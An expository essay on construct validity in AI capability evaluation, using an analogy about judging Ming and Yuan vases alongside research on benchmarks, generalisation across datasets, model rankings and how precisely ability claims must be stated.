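# Construct validity in evaluating AI abilities: when a test result supports a claim about what a model can do

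## What an ability claim says and how a test is built for it

Construct validity is the degree to which a test's results support the way people interpret them. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe an ability such as reasoning directly and have to infer it from a person's answers. People who test artificial intelligence models make a similar inference. They give a model hundreds or thousands of tasks, count the successes, and conclude that it can write software or that it cannot help an amateur with a dangerous virus. Most of these tests now concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in text and produce text.

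Developers and regulators use conclusions from ability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and firms use them to decide whether it can take over a task, as Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). Joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), tells outside evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they develop or run a test.

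### "M is able to X"

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin start *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) from ability claims, which are sentences of the form "M is able to X", where M is a model and X an ability. Examples are "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam" and "CICERO is able to deceive humans" (CICERO is a Meta program that plays the board game Diplomacy). Ability claims are general, like "Jian can hit a home run", rather than about a particular occasion, like "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". They are also about the model alone. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model could not create any by itself, so a claim that they can do this is about the programmers.

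Both letters need to be defined. Harding and Sharadin define M as the model's architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They count anything added to these, such as hidden instructions placed before the user's first message, content filters, and tools the model can call, as part of the circumstances of the test. They admit that this is largely a convention, and that a feature that never varies between evaluations might as well count as part of the model. But some convention is necessary, because two people who both report on "GPT-4" may have tested quite different setups, one of them with a search engine attached. On their view, further training produces a new model, so a result for the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

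In the claim that a model can do X, X is harder to specify. For example, "able to deceive humans" doesn't specify which humans, what they are deceived about, or whether a lie counts if the victim sees through it one turn later. Until someone decides these things, no output of the model is a success or a failure. Harding and Sharadin call this missing decision the operationalisation construct. It generates queries, which are occasions on which the ability could show itself, and supplies a success condition for each query, which is the rule for whether the response counts as doing X. Choosing an operationalisation construct therefore amounts to choosing what doing X successfully means.

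### Kevin and the vases

Their running example is the claim that Kevin can tell vases of China's Ming dynasty from forgeries. The natural way to check is to collect some genuine and forged vases and ask Kevin for a verdict on each. Each vase is a query, and the success condition is that Kevin's verdict agrees with what the tester already knows about the vase. The tester therefore needs an independent way of knowing which vases are genuine before the test begins.

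How well Kevin does also depends on background conditions, such as how good the light is, how long he gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up and feel the glaze. He may fail by candlelight but succeed at noon, even though the lighting is no part of what it means to tell a Ming from a forgery.

The tester could also do something else entirely and ask Kevin to list the general features that distinguish a genuine Ming vase from a forgery. No vase need be present. The claim under test is the same, word for word, but the query is now a request for a list, and the success condition has to be some standard for judging lists. The two tests could easily disagree. A dealer with forty years' practice might produce a poor list and hardly ever misjudge a vase, while a student with the list by heart is taken in by the first competent forgery. Which construct is better depends on what the person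 hiring Kevin needs from him. An auction house wants verdicts; a museum that is training its staff might prefer the list. (A perfect score on the vases would still leave open whether Kevin had simply memorised them.)

### Two-digit addition

A test of a language model has the same parts. For example, the ability might be adding two positive two-digit integers. A query is then a pair of numbers such as (23, 34), and the success condition is that the output matches their sum, 57. Machine learning researchers use the term "gold label" for a correct answer fixed in advance. There are 90 two-digit integers, from 10 to 99, so the tester can list all 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible queries, which usually can't be done for other abilities.

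A language model takes text as input, so an evaluator has to turn each pair of numbers into a prompt. The procedure for doing this is called a prompting strategy, and it is usually a template. For example, the template "What is x + y?" turns (23, 34) into the prompt "What is 23 + 34?". A different template would give "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", which is a new prompt for the same query, with the same right answer. With ten templates, the 8,100 queries yield 81,000 prompts.

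Distinguishing the query from the prompt helps when interpreting different results. Suppose a model does worse with the second template than with the first. The tester has changed a background condition, and the model may well be as good at adding as it was before. If the tester had instead switched to three-digit numbers and seen the same drop, the queries would have changed, and the result would concern a different ability, or at least a wider one.

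A language model's background conditions include the procedures that process its input and output, as well as the wording of the prompt. The core of the model takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A separate component cuts the prompt into tokens beforehand, and another procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, often partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce 57 on one run and 58 on the next. Carro and colleagues, who adopt much of Harding and Sharadin's vocabulary, also count the access method, the auxiliary tools and any limit on the number of queries as background conditions. An evaluation report that omits these conditions leaves out information readers need to interpret the result, as would an account of Kevin's performance that didn't mention the light.

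The success condition can concern the model's internal processing instead of its output. Researchers who study the inner workings of models could require that, while processing (23, 34), the model represents certain properties of the two numbers or carries out a certain kind of computation. That would be another operationalisation construct for the same ability, and it would differ from the first about as much as Kevin's list differs from his verdicts. Most tests in use are behavioural, meaning that they measure only the output.

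### What a benchmark fixes

Evaluators often use a benchmark instead of writing their own queries. A benchmark is one operationalisation of a construct, turned into a dataset and a score. The dataset is a particular set of queries, or sometimes a fixed procedure for generating them, and the score aggregates the successes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in nearly the same way, as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from grade-school mathematics, and the metric is exact match with the correct answer.

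The score itself is normally an average. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the error of a model *f* on a test with *n* questions as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\ell$ a penalty for the distance between that answer and the model's. In the simplest case the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model that misses 10 sums out of 200 then has an error of 0.05, or 95% accuracy.

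If the 200 pairs are a random sample from the 8,100 and were not in the model's training data, the figure estimates the model's accuracy on all 8,100, give or take about three percentage points. Concluding that "the model can do arithmetic" also requires assumptions about how two-digit sums relate to the rest of arithmetic, and the data do not contain them. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. Without the assumptions, a benchmark score measures, at best, performance on one dataset and one problem.

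One of their illustrations is MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model has to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in each image. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard the benchmark as essentially solved. But MNIST is poor evidence that machines can read handwritten correspondence, even if they can, because the dataset contains no words.

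Fixing a construct in this way saves researchers from having to invent queries and lets them compare results using the same definition of success. But Harding and Sharadin argue that because a benchmark is fixed, it cannot be part of the definition of an ability. What people mean by "the model can add" depends on what they use the model for. One product will handle mostly small numbers, another mostly large ones, and users will tolerate different amounts of inaccuracy. A fixed dataset can match only some of these uses, so the ability that the benchmark measures will differ from the one that matters in deployment. Harding and Sharadin call this difference an operationalisation gap and expect every benchmark to have one, especially where the ability is complex.

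Another problem with letting benchmarks define abilities is that most abilities have no benchmark. Nobody has compiled one for organising a particular person's calendar, yet it makes sense to ask whether a model can do it, and people often guess the answer from results on broader tests. For some abilities, such as writing beautiful poetry, a good benchmark may never exist, because nobody can specify in advance a rule for success that works without a reader's judgement. If having an ability just meant scoring well on its benchmark, claims about any of these abilities would be meaningless until somebody built one.

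### Where "construct validity" comes from

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues against the view that an ability is whatever its test measures and that any claim beyond the score is speculation. Its example is hunger. An experimenter can define hunger as the time since an animal last ate, but a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will reject that definition because it ignores, among other things, how much energy the animal has used since. The paper also gives a practical reason. A counsellor has to forecast how people will behave in situations for which nobody has checked the test, and for that needs a general notion such as anxiety, which a list of past correlations does not supply. Anyone who buys an AI model for a new purpose is in much the same position.

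The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked out, between 1950 and 1954, what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. The idea took shape when a subcommittee of Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman considered how the proposed rules would apply to projective techniques, such as asking a patient what an inkblot looks like. A preliminary report called it "congruent validity". The committee ended up with four types of validity. Predictive validity concerns how well a test agrees with an outside measure taken later, and concurrent validity how well it agrees with one taken at the same time. Content validity concerns whether the questions are a fair sample from a defined universe of questions. Construct validity is for cases in which no outside measure or universe of questions is accepted as entirely adequate to define the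 quality being tested. Lee Cronbach and Meehl, both members of the committee, set out the idea at length in 1955, writing for themselves and not for the committee. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

Two-digit addition is an easy case by this standard, because everyone can agree on the 8,100 pairs of numbers. No one has such a list for reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) similarly distinguishes accuracy on linear algebra textbook questions, which an evaluator can measure directly, from "mathematical reasoning", a construct that needs an operational definition and indirect indicators.

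That leaves an awkwardness of vocabulary, because "construct" now has two meanings that are close to opposite. In psychology the construct is the hidden attribute that the tester is after. In Harding and Sharadin's phrase it is the tester's own choice of what to ask and what to count as success. They acknowledge in a footnote that other writers would call this an operationalisation *of* a construct. Most of the literature on AI evaluation follows the psychologists. The International Network's "measurement construct" is the capability that an evaluation aims to measure, and Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, likewise describes the task as connecting a latent construct to a concrete test. Other terms vary too:

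| Source | Target of the test | What the model has to respond to | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding and Sharadin | capability | queries | success condition |
| Bean and colleagues | phenomenon | task | metric |
| Freiesleben | construct or capability | test items | error value for each answer |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | measurement construct | test items | scoring criteria |

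"Construct validity" means the same thing on either usage, since it concerns how well the test fits its target.

### When results are not evidence

A test result needs little defence until someone interprets it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the tester reports only that correlation and how it was obtained, there is no interpretation to dispute. But once the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, others can reasonably ask whether it measures something else, such as academic ambition. Similarly, "the model answered 190 of 200 sums correctly" is a report, while "the model is able to add" is an interpretation that needs justification.

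Harding and Sharadin, crediting an anonymous referee, say that the choice of operationalisation construct is crucial to whether the results bear on the ability claim at all. If the construct bears little resemblance to the ability, good results are not evidence that the model has it, even with more queries or a higher score. Presumably, bad results would then be no evidence that the ability is missing.

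Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models, and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. For the rest, readers have to assume that the score reflects the ability. Freiesleben explains that this is risky with words like "reasoning" because people understand them as they would if the words described a person, and so assume a range of related abilities that nobody has tested.

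Harding and Sharadin illustrate this by slightly changing Kevin's test. The tester uses only vases from another dynasty, such as the Yuan, and Kevin picks out the forgeries. Yuan and Ming vases must be sufficiently similar for this to be evidence that he can detect Ming forgeries, but the example doesn't specify how similar or in which respects.

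## When a test of one ability is evidence about another

Kevin's success at telling genuine Yuan vases from forgeries is evidence that he can do the same with Ming vases only if his way of judging works for both. He might rely on cues such as the shade of the blue, the shape of the foot or the mark on the base. Those cues must also appear on Ming vases, and the ones that suggest a Yuan vase is genuine must suggest the same about a Ming vase. If he doesn't use height or weight to judge, similarities in them don't make his Yuan score more informative about Ming vases.

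The forgeries have to be alike too. Perhaps one modern workshop made all the forged Yuan vases in the test, and Kevin recognises its over-glossy glaze. If that workshop also made the Ming forgeries, he will catch those as well, although he may know almost nothing about either dynasty. If a better forger made the Ming forgeries, Kevin will miss them, even if the genuine Yuan and Ming vases are very similar.

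### What Yuan and Ming vases share

The Yuan dynasty ruled China from 1271 to 1368 and the Ming from 1368 to 1644. Both courts had porcelain made at Jingdezhen, in Jiangxi province. The first imperial kiln there dates from 1278, under the Yuan, and the Ming emperor Yongle later added more, according to Aziatische Keramiek's *Reign marks on Chinese ceramics*. Yuan potters made blue-and-white ware by painting designs in cobalt blue beneath a transparent glaze and firing the piece at high temperature, as *Effect of Luanbai Glaze on the Coloration of Cobalt Pigment* describes. Early Ming potters kept this basic technique, but under the first Ming emperor their designs followed Chinese rather than Islamic taste, which Smarthistory's *Chinese porcelain decoration* attributes to his wish to restore Chinese style at court.

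*Microstructure analysis of "iron spots" on Qinghua porcelain from Jingdezhen imperial kiln* (Wang, Sciau and colleagues, 2023) summarises the generally accepted view that the imperial kiln used iron-rich cobalt pigment from Persia until the Ming dynasty's Xuande reign (1426–1435), when it began to use manganese-rich Chinese ore. Connoisseurs look for the dark specks, known as iron spots, that the imported pigment left where the blue is thickest. These are plentiful on imperial pieces from the Yongle and Xuande reigns and become rarer afterwards. If Kevin takes iron spots as a sign that a vase is genuine, he may judge Yuan vases and Ming vases from about 1410 well, but he will reject genuine imperial vases from 1480. Pieces from private kilns had the spots in almost every period, so the spots are weak evidence of when those pieces were made.

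Yuan and Ming vases differ even more in their reign marks, which name the emperor under whom a piece was made. According to Christie's *A guide to reign marks on Chinese ceramics*, these marks began to appear regularly at the start of the Ming, and buyers would not expect one on anything earlier. Christie's also warns that many later copies carry faked marks. A judge who rejects every vase with a reign mark will therefore do well on supposed Yuan vases and badly on genuine Ming ones. Even if Kevin has no such rule, the Yuan test gives him little practice at telling a real Ming mark from a fake.

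So whether Yuan and Ming vases are "sufficiently similar" depends on the Ming vase. The Yuan test is quite relevant to an unmarked vase from the Yongle reign, made with the same imported pigment, but much less relevant to a marked imperial vase made sixty years later. The auction house would have to decide which Ming vases it means before it could judge how relevant Kevin's Yuan score is.

### How much a Yuan score is worth

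We can work out the size of the effect with invented numbers. Someone who can judge a kind of vase gets 90% of them right, and someone who lacks the ability guesses and gets 50%. Kevin judges 20 vases and gets at least 18 right.

If the vases are Ming, the result is very strong evidence that Kevin can judge Ming vases. An able judge scores 18 or more about 67.7% of the time, and a guesser only about 0.02% of the time. The result therefore multiplies the odds that Kevin has the ability by the ratio of these figures, about 3,360. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability is now above 99.9%.

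If they are Yuan vases, the calculation needs two more numbers. Let *a* be the chance that someone who is able with Ming vases is also able with Yuan vases, and *b* the chance that someone who is not able with Ming vases is nevertheless able with Yuan vases. Assume also that the Yuan score depends on Ming ability only through Yuan ability. The odds that Kevin is able with Ming vases then change by the factor

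$$\frac{0.677\,a + 0.0002\,(1-a)}{0.677\,b + 0.0002\,(1-b)} \approx \frac{a}{b}$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, the factor is 1.5, so even odds become a probability of 60%. The factor is more than two thousand times as large when the same 18 correct verdicts are about Ming vases.

Testing Kevin on more Yuan vases doesn't help, because his score already left little doubt about his Yuan ability. The remaining doubt is whether that ability carries over to Ming vases, so even two thousand Yuan vases would leave the factor at 1.5. A correct verdict on a single Ming vase multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which is more than any number of Yuan vases can do.

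If Kevin gets 10 out of 20 on the Yuan test, he almost certainly can't judge Yuan vases, and the odds that he can judge Ming vases are multiplied by about (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) = 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. A 50% chance falls to 20%. Failing matters more than passing here because most people can judge Yuan vases, whether or not they can judge Ming vases.

The imbalance reverses if the Yuan test is much harder than the other. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05, a pass multiplies the odds by about 10, and a chance-level score only roughly halves them. So when testers have to use a substitute, one that few people without the ability could pass is better for establishing that someone has the ability, and one that nearly everyone with the ability would pass is better for ruling it out. For example, evaluators who want to know whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus may have to test it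 on a harmless one. If 99% of models that could help with the dangerous virus could also help with the harmless one, and 60% of the others could too, then a clear failure divides the odds that the model could help with the dangerous virus by 40, whereas a pass multiplies them by only 1.65.

If *a* and *b* are equal, the Yuan score is no evidence about Kevin's ability with Ming vases. If *b* is larger, as it might be in a trade where people specialise in one dynasty, success with Yuan vases is evidence against ability with Ming vases. Both numbers depend on the group Kevin belongs to. Among museum curators with a general training, the two may differ widely. Among image-recognition models trained only on photographs of Yuan vases, nearly every model would pass the Yuan test whether or not it could judge a Ming vase, so *a* and *b* would both be close to 1. This is one reason to be careful about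 interpreting a model's score as one would a person's, since the values of *a* and *b* that people know from experience are values for people.

The ceiling also depends on the assumed connection between the Yuan score and Ming ability. Perhaps, among people who are able with Yuan vases, those who also know Ming vases get 95% of the Yuan questions right and the others 85%. A long enough Yuan test would then separate the two groups and could push the factor above *a*/*b*. But someone would need evidence beyond the Yuan scores to show that this difference exists.

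### Claiming less, and what it takes to claim more

Even when there is little support for extending the result to Ming vases, the Yuan test still supports the narrower claim that Kevin can tell Yuan vases from forgeries of the sort he was shown, with the full factor of 3,360. A museum with a Yuan collection might want to know exactly that. It would be a mistake to report this result as "Kevin can authenticate antique Chinese porcelain", which is too broad. A claim can also be too narrow. "Kevin was right about these 18 vases" is a safe statement, but it doesn't describe what he is able to do.

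Freiesleben and Zezulka make this narrowing of the claim part of their method. They ask researchers to define the inference they want to draw, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then limit the inference to what the evidence supports. They also divide large inferences into steps, each with its own conditions. Three of these steps apply directly to Kevin.

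| Step | Conclusion about Kevin | Conditions that are enough to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | He would do as well on other Yuan vases from the same source | He has not seen the test vases before; they are independent draws from that source; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | He would do as well on Ming vases | Performance holds up across related problems and collections; scores on one measure are informative about scores on others |
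| Conceptualisation | He is good at authenticating Chinese porcelain | The task captures the essentials of authentication; the vases represent the relevant kinds; the score reflects how well he does it |

Even the first step needs care, because 18 right out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99% for Kevin's true accuracy on such vases. That easily rules out guessing, but the interval is too wide to show that he is right nine times in ten.

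The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a weaker version is often enough. For example, a test setter can sometimes tolerate a little dependence between the test and the people taking it by using a larger sample. The condition for extrapolation is less helpful than it looks, because it nearly repeats the conclusion. To know that Kevin's performance holds up across related collections, we would already need results from some of them. In practice, the evidence has to come from other judges who have taken both tests, or from knowledge of the cues.

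Conceptualisation relies more on argument than on data. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category. Its main benchmark has 1,000 categories, including 90 dog breeds that the organisers added to make the task harder. It accepts only one label per picture, although about a fifth of the pictures have more than one plausible label. A high score is therefore decent evidence of skill at image classification, but a mediocre score could be partly due to the labels. For more abstract abilities, such as legal reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities.

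### Models that took two tests

When many test-takers have sat both tests, real data can replace the invented values of *a* and *b*. Collecting such data from people is expensive, but it is easy to run image classifiers on two tests, and researchers have done so with thousands of them.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set as similar to the first as they could make it. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. Models' accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The best model went from 83% to 72%, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress in the field. With 10,000 pictures in the new set, chance could account for about one point of the drop.

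An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test set. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, and in fact they lost slightly less. The new accuracy of a model was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in per cent, so a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly recover the old scores by using only the easiest pictures they had collected.

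The order of the models hardly changed on the new pictures. The model that had been first came third, the one that had been fourth came first, and AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the boom in deep learning, was 64th both times. So a claim that one model was clearly better than another usually still held, although a claim such as "this model classifies at least 80% of ImageNet-style photographs correctly" did not hold on the new pictures even for the best model.

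Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on new examples of the kind it had learned from and on examples of a different kind. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the models often fell along a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet, and for 98.4% of the variation on satellite images from later years. On wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, it accounted for 88.1% among models pretrained on ImageNet and 53.6% among the others.

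When scores fit a line this closely, a result on the first test is excellent evidence about the second. If "able" means getting 70% of the new ImageNet pictures right, the formula above puts the cutoff at an old score of about 81%. Nearly all the models above that cutoff would be able and nearly all those below it would not, so *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0. But the old test is such good evidence only because researchers have tested many models on both sets and know where the cutoff falls.

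Miller and colleagues also found a clear exception in a dataset where models have to detect breast cancer in tissue samples. The second test uses samples from a hospital that did not contribute to the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. A new hospital that chose one of these models by its original score would have had little idea how accurate it would be on the hospital's own samples.

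### When the pattern breaks

A model can learn to use any feature of its training data that goes with the right answer. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, from MIT EECS, gives the example of a model that learns to associate a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays and then misses the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. Testing the model at a second hospital won't reveal this problem if that hospital uses the marking in the same way, because the model can still succeed by relying on it.

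In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that much of the earlier evidence for a straight-line relationship between scores on two tests comes from second tests that don't reveal when a model depends on a misleading cue. They derived conditions that a second test must meet to reveal this, and showed that the straight line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the line. On their reading, those datasets changed the pictures without changing the misleading cues in a way that would hurt the models. They recommend looking for events that disturb the cues naturally, such as a pandemic. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship, so that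 models that do better on the first test do worse on the second.

An average can hide such a reversal. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to say whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a different source. The correlation between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86. The researchers then searched for groups of X-rays with a different relationship and found one group of 55,000, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original test tended to do worse. The result held for models that had not been used in the search. Groups chosen at random kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified X-rays showed almost no correlation, so difficulty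 alone does not explain the reversal.

An algorithm picked out these X-rays because they reversed the trend, so 77% of the patients at a real hospital wouldn't necessarily look like this group. The group's size also varied widely between datasets, from 6% for one collection of sketches to about half for a set of online comments. A correlation of −0.60 is a tendency among many models and doesn't show that the best model comes last, although it could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data, as MIT EECS quotes one of the researchers as saying. Chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. A clinic that treats many such patients could choose the wrong model if it relied on average performance.

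### What a ranking can support

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) is about a new book on benchmarks by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who regards them as broken but repairable. He thinks much of the trouble comes from looking at scores rather than rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because scores don't carry over even between similar datasets and rankings often do. His most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

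Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly think the evidence is too weak to conclude that error rates on ImageNet carry over to image classification in general, but good enough to conclude that the ranking of models does. The ranking is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether the field is making progress, or which design to build on.

A ranking is not enough to support an ability claim, which says that a model can do something, not that it does it better than others. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case study, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data on more than 4,200 American families to predict outcomes for the children and their households when the children were 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent would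 be laid off. Even the model that came first on layoffs could hardly predict them. The rankings were also partly luck, since the winner for school grades changed more than half the time when researchers redrew the test sample at random.

A ranking can help support a claim about ability if someone in it is already known to have that ability. If the auction house knows that Jian reliably detects Ming forgeries, Kevin ranks above Jian on Yuan vases, and rankings carry over from Yuan to Ming, then Kevin can probably detect Ming forgeries too. Only Jian's Ming results show what level of skill is enough. Without them, Kevin might be the best of a group in which nobody can detect Ming forgeries.

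The ImageNot result is also about model designs rather than finished models. The researchers retrained each design on the new data and found that certain designs learn better than others on both datasets. A buyer of a finished model usually wants to know what it will do without retraining, which the ranking of designs doesn't establish.

Language models add another difficulty, because outsiders rarely know what web text their developers trained them on. One model may have seen far more material resembling a test than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has crammed harder for the exam. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they are supposed to measure similar skills. They then gave every model the same extra training on material for each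 task before testing it. The rankings now agreed almost perfectly, and the scores could be closely approximated using one number for each model's overall strength and one number for how each benchmark's scores scale with that strength.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. It also makes it more reasonable to use one benchmark to predict how models would compare on another, provided someone prepares them all first. But extra training changes a model's parameters, so the resulting ranking compares what the models could do after preparation. That should be very useful to someone who plans to train a model further for a particular job, but someone who plans to use a model as it comes needs to know what it can do now, and scores from before the extra training may be more relevant.

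Hardt points to another source of instability in benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Combining rankings is a version of the problem of combining votes, which has no perfect solution. Adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones, even though the strong models' abilities haven't changed.

### Whether similarity is too vague

One might object that this reasoning depends on similarity, and that any two things are similar in some respects and different in others. A supporter of Kevin will point to the kilns and the glaze, and a sceptic to the marks and the manganese. If each can choose which respects count, "sufficient similarity" can't settle their disagreement.

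The objection is right about overall similarity. Before the accuracy-on-the-line results, theorists had tried to use the total distance between two datasets to calculate the most a model's accuracy could change from one to the other. Miller and colleagues point out that these bounds are so loose that they allow almost any outcome, and that they do not predict the straight lines that appeared in the data. Careful researchers made the rebuilt ImageNet about as similar to the original as they could, and scores still dropped by more than ten points.

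But the argument from Yuan to Ming depends on whether the cues Kevin uses also work on Ming vases, not on overall similarity, and the sceptic and the supporter can test this. They can cover the bases of the vases and see whether his verdicts change, or bring in forgeries from another workshop. They can also show him a few Ming vases. Using the earlier numbers, five correct verdicts in a row would multiply the odds by about 19 and make most of the argument about kilns and glazes unnecessary.

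Sometimes no such test is possible and the judgement stays rough, but it can still be precise enough to be useful. If everyone agrees that *a* is about 0.9 but estimates of *b* range from 0.3 to 0.8, a perfect Yuan record raises a 50% probability to between 53% and 75%. An auction house that wants to be 95% sure of its expert can therefore tell that the record isn't enough, without settling how similar the vases are.

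## Stating the claim and choosing the test questions

An auction house that wants to be 95% sure that its expert, Kevin, can detect Ming forgeries must first specify which vases he will see, how many mistakes are tolerable, and whether he may consult a colleague. Claims about AI models are usually at least as vague as "Kevin can detect Ming forgeries." According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, so they describe a good score on mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning" without justifying the inference.

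A usable claim names the system, the tasks, the level of reliability and the setting. The system may be the model alone or the model with a search engine and a calculator, and the two can perform very differently. A model that makes mistakes in twelve-digit multiplication will stop making them if it passes the problem to a calculator. The reliability needed depends on the ability. A developer may worry if a model writes hate speech in any situation at all, whereas a translation service needs its model to succeed on nearly every request. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, adds to this list the decision that the score will inform, which often settles the other points. For example, a program that is right about 90% of film reviews may be good enough to choose which reviews an editor reads first, but not to delete reviews automatically.

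### Vases Kevin has seen before

Suppose an auctioneer employs Kevin to spot forged Ming vases and shows him only vases he has seen before. Kevin has memorised which ones are forgeries, so he is right nearly every time, but he would have to guess about a new vase. "Kevin can detect Ming forgeries" could mean that he can do this job, which is true, or that he can detect Ming forgeries in general, which is false.

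The same can happen with a language model. Some customer-service systems let people pick from a fixed menu of questions. If a model has memorised a good answer to every item on the menu, it can do that job, and the firm may not care how it would handle anything else. But the claim that it can do the job may no longer hold if the menu changes. If the auctioneer takes in new stock, so that one vase in five is new to Kevin, and he gets 99% of the familiar vases right and 50% of the new ones, his accuracy falls to 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 50 = 89.2%. The auctioneer could not have predicted this drop from any test on the old stock.

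A model can also have a general ability that it lacks in a particular deployment. If a content filter catches every piece of malware a model writes before the user sees it, the product can't produce malware, although the model inside it can. Someone deciding whether to subscribe to the product needs the claim about the product. A regulator needs the general claim when considering what would happen if the model's parameters leaked and anyone could run it without the filter.

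To test a claim about a specific deployment, an evaluator draws queries from those the system will receive and keeps fixed whatever its users can't change. Users of a commercial chatbot can change little except the wording of the prompt, so the test should vary the wording.

### Which evidence the claim needs

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues set out a procedure that starts with the claim and works back to the evidence. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, or about something directly measurable, which they call a criterion. If the claim is about a criterion, the evaluator then asks whether the test measures that criterion or a different one. If they differ, the evaluator must state whether the result supports the claim directly or through a construct.

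Their example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Someone might infer that it can also answer the questions in a linear algebra textbook. This is a modest step that anyone can check by giving several models both sets of questions. One could reach the same conclusion indirectly, by arguing that solving Olympiad problems shows mathematical reasoning and that mathematical reasoning is enough to answer the textbook questions. This argument needs much more support, because either half could be wrong. Claiming that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a bigger step still, since expertise includes abilities that Olympiad problems don't test.

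Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues apply the procedure to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers often cite as evidence of reasoning.

| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion that the test measures | The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | The questions cover the subject, and the result holds wherever the claim is supposed to hold |
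| A different criterion | Models with higher GPQA scores do better on PhD qualifying exams | The same, plus evidence that one score predicts the other |
| A construct | The model has a general ability to reason | The same, plus evidence that the test captures the parts of reasoning, agrees with other tests of it, and separates it from things like memorised knowledge |

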